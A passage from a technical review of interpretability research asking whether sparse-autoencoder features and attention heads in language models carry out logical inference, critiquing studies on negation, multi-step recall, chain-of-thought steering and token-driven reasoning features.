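Wang and Lei steered with whole vectors, so their results can't show that any single feature is responsible for a step of inference. Other researchers have edited features or attention heads directly. Their studies range from formal logic with invented words to the words a model uses when it writes out its reasoning.

### Negation in invented words

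Negation, one of the simplest logical operations, turns a true statement into a false one, whatever the statement is about. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Tariq, Cong and colleagues looked for SAE features that perform this operation.

The first experiments used GPT-2 Small, which did little better than chance on synthetic logic problems. Its answers depended mostly on which words were in the prompt rather than how they were combined. The main experiments therefore used the much larger Gemma-2-27B, with problems written in made-up words. For example, a prompt might state that no blicket is a dax and that Tob is a blicket, then ask whether Tob is a dax. The made-up words prevent the model from answering from general knowledge. If the prompt said that no fish is a mammal, the model could get the answer from biology and ignore the word "no".

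Tariq and colleagues found a small set of features at layer 10 of 46 that were active on "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". Editing these features reversed the model's logical conclusion. Removing features in the early layers weakened later representations by about 40%, though this figure measures the model's internal activity, not its answers.

The invented words rule out world knowledge as an explanation, and the range of negative expressions rules out a feature for the word "not" alone. It is harder to tell whether the features perform negation or only signal that a negative expression is present. Editing them would reverse the conclusion in both cases, because the computation that performs negation could depend on that signal. Double negatives such as "Tob never fails to dax", where the negatives cancel, could separate the two. A feature that signals negative expressions should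 be active on both "never" and "fails", while a feature for the meaning of the whole sentence should be inactive by the end.

Feature labels are too vague to settle whether a feature represents negation in general or the word "not". For example, Neuronpedia lists a feature from the same layer of the same model that is active on words such as "not", "don't" and "isn't". One language model described it as "explicit grammatical negation in sentences", and another as the word "not" in negative statements or denials. This feature may not be one of those in the study.

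Studies of other models suggest what happens after the early layers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested two possible mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads might attend to the negated phrase and suppress related concepts, or the model might build a representation of the whole negative phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. They found both, and the second was more prominent. *How Language Models Compute Negation* compares factual prompts with and without a negation in Gemma-3 and Qwen3. The negation first merged with the relation that the prompt asks about, and the combined information reached the last position in the middle to late layers. The study found no separate mechanism that reversed an answer after the model had computed it.

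In both studies, the model combines the negation with the content of the sentence. The layer 10 features in Gemma-2-27B could be an early input to a process like this. If so, they would be necessary for handling negation, but later layers would carry out the logical operation.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Longer arguments need intermediate conclusions. The clearest evidence that a feature can represent one comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. The *Biology* paper uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

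The right answer is Austin. Inferring it requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The word "Texas" is not in the prompt. The model could also answer without this inference if it has learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which often occur in the same texts.

The attribution graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features that promote the name of a capital to activate features that promote "Austin". The other route was direct but weaker. The researchers grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

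To test the middle step, Lindsey and colleagues turned down the Texas features and inserted the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still said "Dallas", but the model now answered "Sacramento". Inserting features for Georgia produced "Atlanta". Features for places that are not US states, such as China, also produced the corresponding capital, but the researchers had to make them stronger.

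This swap is more informative than removing the Texas features. If the model stops outputting "Austin" after a removal, the edit may have damaged the model. A swap should produce one particular new answer that appears nowhere in the prompt, and random damage would be very unlikely to produce the right capital several times in a row. The result also shows that the later steps use whichever state the features represent.

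The example has the form of a deduction, but the model recalls both facts from memory. In JustLogic, the model has to use attention to find the premises in the paragraph, and these attribution graphs don't explain that step. The researchers also chose this example from their successes. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Moving chain-of-thought features between prompts

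Chain-of-thought prompting encourages a model to write out its steps, often by showing it worked examples. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) tested whether features from a prompt with worked examples help on a prompt without them. They used the GSM8K arithmetic problems and two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The first prompt had three worked examples followed by the problem, and the second had only the problem.

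They trained SAEs on layer 2 activations at the last token of the prompt, with four or eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. For each problem, they ranked features by how much their activity differed between the plain prompt and the worked-example prompt. They then ran the plain prompt with the top $K$ features set to their values from the worked-example prompt, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer.

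In the larger model, transferring two features raised the log-probability of the right answer by more than 2.5 with the smaller dictionary and 3.2 with the larger one. Transferring more features raised it less, by about 1.8 and 2.4. In the 70-million-parameter model, the same procedure made the right answer less likely.

A rise of 2.5 multiplies a probability by about 12, which could mean going from 0.01% to 0.12%, in which case the model would still get the problem wrong. The worked examples also indicate that a number should come next, and features for this would raise the probability of every wrong number along with the right one. Comparing the probability of the right answer with that of a plausible wrong number would remove this effect.

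Most surprisingly, randomly chosen features often worked better than the top-ranked ones in the larger model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

This result may come from the SAE's reconstruction rather than from the transferred features. Each transfer replaces the model's real activation with the reconstruction, which could change the output by itself. The smaller dictionary has 10,240 features, and nearly all of them are inactive on any one token, so two features drawn at random would usually be zero in both runs and transferring them would change nothing. A run with zero features transferred would measure the effect of the reconstruction alone, but the published curves start at one or two features. The paper describes the random features both as drawn from the whole dictionary and as drawn only from features active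 on the worked-example prompt. This explanation is weaker if the second description is correct.

The ranking may also be flawed, because Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt. If they also used separate SAEs to compute the differences, features with the same number wouldn't correspond, and a ranking by difference would be close to random. That would explain why random features did equally well.

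Even without these problems, the experiment would provide little evidence about inference. It uses activations from the second of 32 layers, taken at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. At most, it shows that worked examples change these activations in a way that makes the right answer more likely.

### Features chosen by the vocabulary of thinking aloud

Before they answer, reasoning models write long trains of thought full of words such as "perhaps", "wait" and "alternatively". Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used these words to look for reasoning features. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of their main model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to reason using text from DeepSeek-R1.

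To pick the words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary written solutions to the same problems. They took words that were much more frequent in the reasoning, dropped those that are common in books, and chose ten of the rest by hand. They then gave each feature a ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = p_i^{\text{near}} \, H_i^{0.7} - p_i^{\text{away}} .$$

Here $p_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and $p_i^{\text{away}}$ is its share everywhere else. The factor $H_i$ is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. Suppose a feature has 0.4% of the activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. Its score is 0.3% if it responds to all ten words equally, about 0.07% if it responds to two, and −0.1% if it responds only to "wait".

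Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered with each feature by adding its decoder direction at twice the feature's maximum activity. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, nine features improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to four points.

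They tested those nine features on three benchmarks, along with feature 3942, which had made the answers shorter. The table shows some of the results, based on the majority answer from four attempts, with the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| Feature 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
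| Feature 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| Feature 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Galichin and colleagues emphasise that steering made the model think for longer, but extra length can't explain the largest gain on AIME. That gain came from steering feature 61104, which shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks.

Chance might explain the gains from steering. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% is four more problems solved, and it is the best result out of ten features. The first selection could also have been mostly luck. If all 46 features were useless and steering with them changed the MATH-500 score at random, with a standard deviation of three questions, about nine would still gain at least half a point. The MATH-500 scores in the table are for the same problems that the researchers used to choose the features. They did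 not use the other two benchmarks for this, and six features beat the unsteered model on both, but all six comparisons use the same unsteered result, so an unlucky unsteered run would make every feature look good. Features drawn at random from the same SAE, and put through the same selection, would give a much better baseline.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that even a solid gain in accuracy would not show that a feature represents reasoning, because simple changes to the wording can raise scores on the same benchmarks.

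In the last experiment, Galichin and colleagues investigated where the 46 features come from. They trained an SAE on the base Llama model with ordinary text, then continued its training in stages with the reasoning model, reasoning text or both. They counted a feature as present if some direction in the new SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

| Model and text used to train the SAE | Share of the 46 features present |
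|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 51% or 60%, depending on the order |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the features are more than word detectors. In the third row, the base model is given the same "wait" and "perhaps", but its SAE has almost none of the features. However, the original SAE was also trained on the reasoning model, and half of its training data was mostly similar reasoning text, so the last row should match it best for any kind of feature. If 200 unrelated features from the original SAE followed the same pattern, the result would not be specific to reasoning. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may also have rotated a direction the base model already had, which would make it fail the cosine test.

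### Thinking and answering directly

Cheng and colleagues, who trained separate SAEs for a model's thinking and non-thinking modes, also weakened or switched off features in the thinking mode. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and chose the three features with the highest total activity at layer 13. The most active, feature 4416, responded to intermediate calculations and to phrases such as "Wait, let's see". The researchers reduced each feature's activity by 10% to 100%, but only while the model was writing its reasoning.

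The results were drastic:

| Feature suppressed | Change in output length | Answers still in a box | Change in hesitation phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +454% | 0% | +34.2 |
| 4416 | +410% | 10% | −19.4 |
| 8893 | +107% | 0% | −4.3 |

The model normally gives its final answer in the box. It also used much less mathematical notation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share features, and that the model compensates for a blocked reasoning feature by writing more.

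A simpler explanation is that the edit broke the model. These three features contribute more activity than any others, so removing one subtracts a large vector from the residual stream on many tokens. Subtracting an equally large vector in a random direction might also produce long, repetitive text with no final answer. The 63% fall in lexical diversity for feature 28634 is also hard to interpret, because the measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words and so falls as a text gets longer. If a text becomes five and a half times as long and uses twice as many different words, the measure drops by 64%.

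None of these measures tests whether the model's reasoning was correct. Features 28634 and 4416 have opposite effects on hesitation phrases, which suggests that they play different roles in the model's writing style but does not show that either plays a role in inference.

The comparison between modes has a similar limit. On easy problems, connectives and words for steps made up 6.1% of the tokens that activated the top 20 features in thinking mode, against 2.9% in the other mode. Mathematical symbols made up 15.6% in thinking mode and 22.3% in the other. Text that explains its steps contains more connectives and fewer symbols than text that goes straight to the solution, so these figures could reflect only that difference in the text.

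### Logic applied outside the model

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, report much larger improvements on deduction, but a separate program does the deducing. They treat SAE features as propositions, meaning statements that can be true or false. The method has four steps:

1. Find the features that best distinguish tokens labelled with a concept from other tokens, and set a threshold for when the concept counts as present.
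2. Run the model on a question and record which concepts exceed their thresholds.
3. Pass these concepts to a logic program, which applies a list of if-then rules until nothing new follows.
4. Steer the model towards the program's conclusion, for example by adding a decoder direction for "True" or "False".

One of the tests, PrOntoQA, uses invented words. In one problem, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. The model has to decide whether the statement "Alex is not fast" is true.

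Llama-3.1-8B got about half of these questions right, no better than guessing. With the program's help, it got 95.0% right on problems with one step, 95.6% with three steps and 95.3% with five. GPT-4o, working from the text alone, fell from 97.3% with one step to 66.4% with five. Helff and colleagues point out that their method doesn't get worse on longer problems, as one would expect from a program that follows rules without making mistakes. The remaining errors must come from recognising the concepts or from steering the answer.

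The comparison is also uneven. The unaided models received the rules as sentences, while the program received them already translated into logic. The researchers chose the directions for "True" and "False" by hand. In PrOntoQA, the program could have found the word "lempus" with a simple text search, so the SAE features may not have added much.

Another test, which gives better evidence about the features, describes the colours of a train's carriages and asks the model to name the country whose flag has those colours in that order. In the harder version, a red carriage may be "painted like a tomato", so a search for the word "red" would fail. On this version, Gemma-2-9B scored 25.7% alone and 86.0% with the method. When the colours were named outright, it scored 35.3% alone and 93.7% with the method. The features must therefore carry some information about the colour red that does not depend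 on the word "red".

A feature that represents a proposition could help researchers study real inference. They could run the unaided model on the question about Alex and check whether the features for "vumpus", "shumpus" and "zumpus" become active in turn, even though the question mentions none of them. If they do, replacing one with a feature for a different category should change the answer, as replacing Texas with California did.

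### Reweighting attention in logic problems

*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies attention heads and doesn't use SAEs. The prompt numbers each rule and includes two worked examples, in which the solution cites rules by number and keeps a running list of the facts derived so far.

They plotted the attention patterns of Qwen3-8B's last layer on a problem from ProofWriter, another deduction dataset, and described three types of head. In anchor heads, tokens attend mostly to themselves. In aggregation heads, many later tokens attend to a newly derived fact, such as "Gary is round". In copy heads, a span of text attends to an earlier copy of itself, for example when the model adds "Gary is round" to its list of facts.

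Nguyen and colleagues compare these patterns to logical operations such as selecting a rule and updating what is known. But heads can attend to the current token or copy earlier text in many kinds of text. A head that copies "Gary is round" into a list of facts might also copy an item into a shopping list. The patterns alone also don't show that the heads affect the answer.

The intervention picks out anchor and copy heads automatically. It marks every attention weight above a threshold and computes the share of marked weights that continue along a diagonal of the attention map. Heads with a share above 0.3 qualify. For these heads, the method then changes the attention scores between a rule's number and the text of the rules:

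$$S_{ij} \rightarrow \begin{cases} S_{ij} + c \cdot \text{median}(S) + b & \text{if } j \text{ is in the text of the same rule,} \\ -\infty & \text{if } j \text{ is in the text of another rule.} \end{cases}$$

The constants $c$ and $b$ set the strength of the changes, and the researchers can apply either change alone. Suppose the label "Rule14" gives a score of 1 to a word in rule 14 and a score of 2 to a word in rule 8. The softmax weights are then 0.27 and 0.73. Adding 2 to the first score swaps these weights, and blocking rule 8 gives the first word all the weight.

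This raised accuracy on four logic problem sets, in models from the Qwen, Phi and OLMo families with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The result suggests that the models sometimes fail because they don't keep a rule's number linked to its content, and that attention patterns matter for this kind of deduction. It is another reason to freeze the attention patterns when testing a deduction vector.

The improvement doesn't show that these heads perform logical operations, because the researchers tell the model which text belongs to which number, and it would otherwise have to retrieve that itself. The same help might also work for a recipe with numbered steps. To show that the selected heads matter, the gain has to be larger than that from reweighting the same number of randomly chosen heads.

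### How far each study goes

The table separates three kinds of evidence: features or heads that correlate with reasoning, edits that change the output, and edits that change one identifiable step of an inference.

| Study | Correlation | Effect on output | Specific step of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariq and colleagues, Gemma-2-27B | Features active on several kinds of negative expression | Yes, the conclusion reverses | Partly: the features may signal a negation without performing it |
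| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Texas features active although the prompt doesn't name the state | Yes, the answer changes to the capital of the inserted place | Yes, from the city to its state, using remembered facts |
| Chen and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | Features differ between prompts with and without worked examples | Yes, but random features often do better | No |
| Galichin and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | Features active near words such as "perhaps" | Reasoning length changes; gains in accuracy are uncertain | No |
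| Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Features highly active in thinking mode | Yes, on length and format; accuracy not measured | No |
| Helff and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | Features indicate which concepts are present | Yes, through a logic program and steering | No, the program makes the inference |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen-3, Phi-4 and OLMo-2 | Attention patterns resemble steps of a written deduction | Yes, accuracy rises | Partly: looking up a rule, with the link supplied from outside |

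## Testing whether a feature responds to reasoning or to wording

In most of these studies, researchers noticed a feature because it was active on text that contains reasoning. Such a feature may respond only to the style of that text, which often introduces steps with phrases such as "first, I need to". Ma, Liang and colleagues tested hundreds of candidate features in six open models and found none that they would call a genuine reasoning feature (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*).

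### Three criteria

Ma and colleagues require three things of a reasoning feature:

1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
2. It stays inactive on text that has the vocabulary of reasoning but no reasoning.
3. It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning and keeps the logic.

For example, a feature that represents a change of plan should be active on "The bridge is closed. We'll take the ferry after all" and inactive on "Wait here for the ferry", while a feature that detects the word "wait" would do the opposite.

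Meeting only the third criterion is weak evidence that a feature responds to reasoning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for features that stay active when the same problem appears in several languages. The most consistent ones were active on the full stop or colon before the answer, on the word that introduces the answer ("is" in English, "ist" in German) and on tokens that begin a step. These features stay active across languages because the translated solutions have the same layout.

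### Choosing the candidates

To find features that meet the first criterion, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They recorded each feature's highest activity in each passage and ranked the features by Cohen's $d$,

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s} ,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average over passages and $s$ is the standard deviation within the two groups. If a feature's peak averages 5 on reasoning passages and 3 on the rest, and $s$ is 2.5, then $d$ is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates, provided they also passed some minimum requirements.

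They selected candidate features separately with two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of questions on many subjects. If the candidates represented reasoning in general, both datasets should yield many of the same features. In the Gemma-3 models, the two lists of 100 had only 11 to 32 features in common.

Choosing features this way makes a high failure rate likely. It also selects features that respond to mathematics or first-person writing, and using the highest activity in a passage favours features that are active on one recurring word. Many researchers choose reasoning features by similar contrasts, so the test is relevant to their work, but it is less informative about features chosen in other ways. For instance, Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained on a reasoning model, but they selected new candidates from it and did not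 test the original 46 features as a set.

### Why sparsity might favour a recurring word

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect word detectors. In their model, an activation during reasoning is

$$h = a v_1 + b g .$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue, such as the word "wait", that is always present with strength $a$. The vector $g$ stands for whatever varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and how the writer divides the problem into steps. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and varies equally along $k-1$ other directions. The SAE already has $k$ perpendicular decoder directions, one for each dimension. Its feature activations minimise the usual SAE loss, with sparsity weight $\lambda$.

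The best choice shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is a single coordinate, so it keeps $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part has to share its length among many coordinates, each typically of size $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. With enough dimensions, almost all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem gives an upper limit on the share of the varied part's squared length that the SAE recovers on average:

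$$\text{share} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b} .$$

With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the threshold is 0.2. The exact shares in the last column come from a formula in the proof.

| Dimensions of the varied part | Typical coordinate | $u$ | Upper limit on share | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
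| 400 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 |

A cue with $a = 1$ keeps 0.8 of its length in all three cases. TopK SAEs have a similar problem. A TopK SAE that allows ten active features recovers at most 38% of a varied part with 400 dimensions and at most 5% of one with 4,000.

The model is very idealised, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. It describes the best code for one activation and leaves out how an SAE learns its dictionary. Real variation is unlikely to be equal in every direction, and a trained SAE could learn a feature for a common combination.

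The most important assumption is that the word has a fixed direction and the reasoning does not. If valid inference also had a fixed direction, the SAE would preserve it as well as it preserves "wait". The theorem explains how an SAE could keep the word and lose the reasoning, but only experiments can show whether reasoning has a fixed direction.

### Inserting the words

Token injection tests the second criterion. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues:

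1. Rank the tokens in the reasoning dataset by the feature's average activity on them, and rank pairs and triples of tokens in the same way.
2. Take 500 ordinary passages as a baseline.
3. Insert some of the top-ranked tokens into ordinary passages in eight ways. One puts three tokens at the start, another scatters them, and others use pairs, triples or the words that usually come before a token.
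4. Compute Cohen's $d$ between the altered passages and the baseline for each method.
5. Classify the feature by its largest effect.

| Class | Largest effect | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$ | $p < 0.01$ |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$ | $p < 0.01$ |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$ | $p < 0.05$ |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$ | or $p \ge 0.05$ at any size |

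The researchers ran the test in 22 configurations, meaning combinations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. Their main result comes from 14 of these, in which the inserted tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. The other eight extend the range slightly in both directions:

| Models | Configurations | Any token-driven class | Token-driven ($d \ge 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
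| Gemma-3 (4B and 12B), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) | 4 | 43–56% | 1–8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, other ranking methods | 2 | 95–96% | 59–65% |

The middle column includes weak effects, some of which can be very weak. If activity followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random altered passage activates the feature more than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. A $d$ of 0.8 would mean 71%. By the stricter measure, token-driven features are common in Gemma-3 and rare in Gemma-2, so the finding that a few words activate these features depends a lot on the model and its SAE.

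Even so, many of the effects are large given that the three inserted tokens make up less than 5% of a passage. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting them raised the candidate features' average activity from 417 to 550, close to the 558 produced by real reasoning text. The medians were further apart, at 69 with the inserted tokens and 144 on reasoning text.

The baseline passages had nothing inserted into them, so some of the increase might come from interrupting the text. Inserting three unrelated words would measure this effect. The test also shows that the words can activate a feature, but not whether the feature activates without them. If a feature responds both to "wait" and to changes of plan that no such word marks, the procedure would count it as token-driven and drop it without trying any paraphrases.

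### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to try to disprove that the context-dependent features detect reasoning. They tested up to 20 features from each configuration. For each one, they gave Gemini the feature's top tokens and some passages with its activity marked, and had Gemini guess what pattern the feature detects. Gemini then wrote five passages that contain this pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that had activated the feature strongly.

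Suppose the feature's highest activity on the original passages is 10. A passage without reasoning counts as a false positive if it activates the feature above 5, and a paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activity stays below 0.5. The search stops after finding three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then makes a final judgement from all the evidence.

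One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on a solution that divides 17 sweets between two children, in sentences that begin "First, I should consider". It was inactive on a paraphrase stating that 17 divided by 2 is 8 with 1 left over, but strongly active on a passage about checking car tyres that begins "First, I need to determine". Gemini's interpretation was that the feature detects a first-person style of announcing the next step.

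None of the 248 features from the main configurations passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. None of the 117 features from the other three models passed either.

The search looks for a few failures and doesn't estimate how often a feature fails. If each paraphrase had a 10% chance of stopping a feature from activating, 50 paraphrases would include at least three failures 89% of the time. But of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% took at most two rounds, or about ten paraphrases. A feature with a 10% failure rate would fail at least three times in ten paraphrases only 7% of the time, so most of the features probably had much higher failure rates, although Gemini's paraphrases were meant to make them fail.

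Some of the counterexamples are debatable. The passage about tyres describes someone working out whether a tyre needs air and where to find the right pressure, which is simple practical reasoning. A paraphrase of a plan for discussing the ethics of AI drops the plan and states only that the risks are greatest when companies collect data, so a planning feature should not activate on it. Many other paraphrases do keep the reasoning steps, including several that subtract 27 from 100 by borrowing.

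Gemini also proposed the explanation, wrote the tests and judged the result. Running the same procedure on features with an undisputed meaning, such as one for French text, would show how often a good feature passes.

### Steering with the candidates

In a small additional study, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three candidates, each at twice its highest activity.

| Feature added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
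|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and scores well below that suggest many outputs no longer contained a readable answer. The study therefore gives no sign that these features improve reasoning at this strength. It also can't show that the model doesn't use them, because a random vector of the same length might lower scores as much.

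### Could any single feature pass?

Ordinary features also miss text they should respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new passages resembling those that activate a feature, then measured how often the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features in Gemma-2-2B with clear interpretations, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the new passages that failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from real activating passages, compared with 83% of the real passages themselves.

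About 6% of clear features are unreliable even on very similar text. The other 94% do reasonably well, but a new passage for a watermelon feature may contain the word "watermelon", which the third criterion doesn't allow. Tian and colleagues' results therefore don't show how many ordinary features would remain reliable under a thorough paraphrase.

A different kind of SAE seems to do better. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE on the averages, so that each feature describes a whole passage. They looked for features of five relations: causal explanation, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and induction. For each relation, they chose one feature, fixed its threshold, and tested it on 100 new passages and two rewrites of each. One rewrite kept the reasoning but removed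 the cue words, and the other kept the cue words and topic but removed the reasoning.

For backtracking, the passage-level feature detected 66% of the rewrites without cue words, while features from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. This is good evidence that some of the failures in Ma and colleagues' tests come from the SAE rather than the language model.

The comparison is harder on the token-level SAEs, however, because the rewrites removed the words that had activated their features and put those words into the passages without reasoning. Wang and colleagues also report the average of how often a feature detects reasoning without its cues and how often it ignores those cues when there is no reasoning. A feature that never activates would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and one family of passage-level SAEs scored 59.2% to 64.0%, depending on a setting.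 The features in that family are clearly better than word detectors but still unreliable.

None of the five relations is deduction. A feature for backtracking might also respond to any story in which a plan goes wrong, even though the model is only processing a description of someone's change of plan and doesn't have to revise its own.

### Reasoning spread over many features

The theorem suggests that reasoning might be spread over many weak features. Ma and colleagues accept this possibility and limit their conclusion to single features.

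*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) provides some evidence that features respond to reasoning. A small neural network used all the features of a reasoning step to predict whether the step was correct and whether it followed logically. Its accuracy was at least 10% higher than always choosing the more common answer. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so the network may have learned to predict which steps that model labels as logical. It may also have combined wording cues spread across several features.

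A group of features can also respond to wording rather than reasoning, so it should have to pass the same tests as a single feature. The tests would use the group's combined prediction in place of one feature's activity.

### Words that do some of the reasoning

Writing "therefore" may be part of how a model reasons, since the word commits it to drawing a conclusion next. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, estimated how closely a reasoning model's activation at each token was related to the correct answer. The relationship strengthened sharply at no more than 5% of the tokens, where the activations often corresponded to words such as "So", "Wait" and "Therefore". Preventing the model from writing these words significantly lowered its accuracy, while suppressing the same number of random tokens had little effect.

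Other experiments found less damage. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), discouraging a model from writing "wait", "hmm", "but" and five similar expressions barely changed its accuracy on MATH-500 and saved about 1,000 tokens per answer. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) also reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance after banning a list of reflective words.

The choice of words may explain some of the disagreement. The list of eight expressions contains neither "so" nor "therefore", and words that draw a conclusion may matter more than words that express doubt. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, found a pattern that fits this in one 32-billion-parameter model. The average probability of starting a paragraph with "Therefore" was 4.1% in correct solutions and 1.6% in wrong ones, while for "Wait" it was 15.4% and 25.8%. But harder problems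 probably lead to more hesitation and more mistakes, so this correlation doesn't show that either word changes the answer.

Features linked to such words can affect what a model does. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found features that make "wait" more or less likely, and changing them led the model to start again, double-check or recall what it knew. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selected features that promote the keywords of a reasoning strategy, then kept those that controlled the strategy best. Using them to redirect a model from wrong paths raised its accuracy by seven percentage points. Sinii and colleagues' opening words are a simpler example of this effect.

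These results are a good reason not to dismiss a feature because it is tied to a word, but they don't make it an inference feature. If a feature makes the model write "therefore", the later layers still have to compute what follows, and the feature would also promote the word before a false conclusion. "Promotes conclusion words" is a more accurate label, and more useful to someone who wants to know how a steering vector works.

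### Activity and use

All three criteria concern when a feature is active, not whether it affects the answer. Chen and colleagues measured such effects but didn't test the same features on paraphrases. Showing that a feature takes part in deduction requires both kinds of evidence. Its activation has to track the logic when the wording changes, and restoring or inserting the feature has to change the model's conclusion.

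### A test set for logic

Logic is easier to test than reasoning in general, because validity has an exact definition: an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A single change of word order can make a valid argument invalid:

- **Valid:** Every wug is a fep. Mira is a wug. Therefore, Mira is a fep.
- **Invalid:** Every fep is a wug. Mira is a wug. Therefore, Mira is a fep.

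In the second argument, Mira could be a wug that isn't a fep. Both arguments contain the same words, and their last two sentences are identical, so a feature for "therefore", for "every" or for short formal sentences should be about equally active on both. If "wug" and "fep" have the same number of tokens, the later words are also at the same positions.

One pair of arguments isn't enough to show that a feature represents validity, because the feature could be detecting the order of the categories in the rule instead. The category in the second sentence ("wug") comes first in the rule in the valid argument and second in the invalid one. Arguments that deny something reverse this pattern, as the third and fourth rows show. The activities are invented for illustration.

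| Argument | Valid | "Therefore" feature | Word-order feature | Validity feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every wug is a fep. Mira is a wug. Therefore, Mira is a fep. | Yes | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Every fep is a wug. Mira is a wug. Therefore, Mira is a fep. | No | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Every wug is a fep. Mira is not a fep. Therefore, Mira is not a wug. | Yes | 2.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
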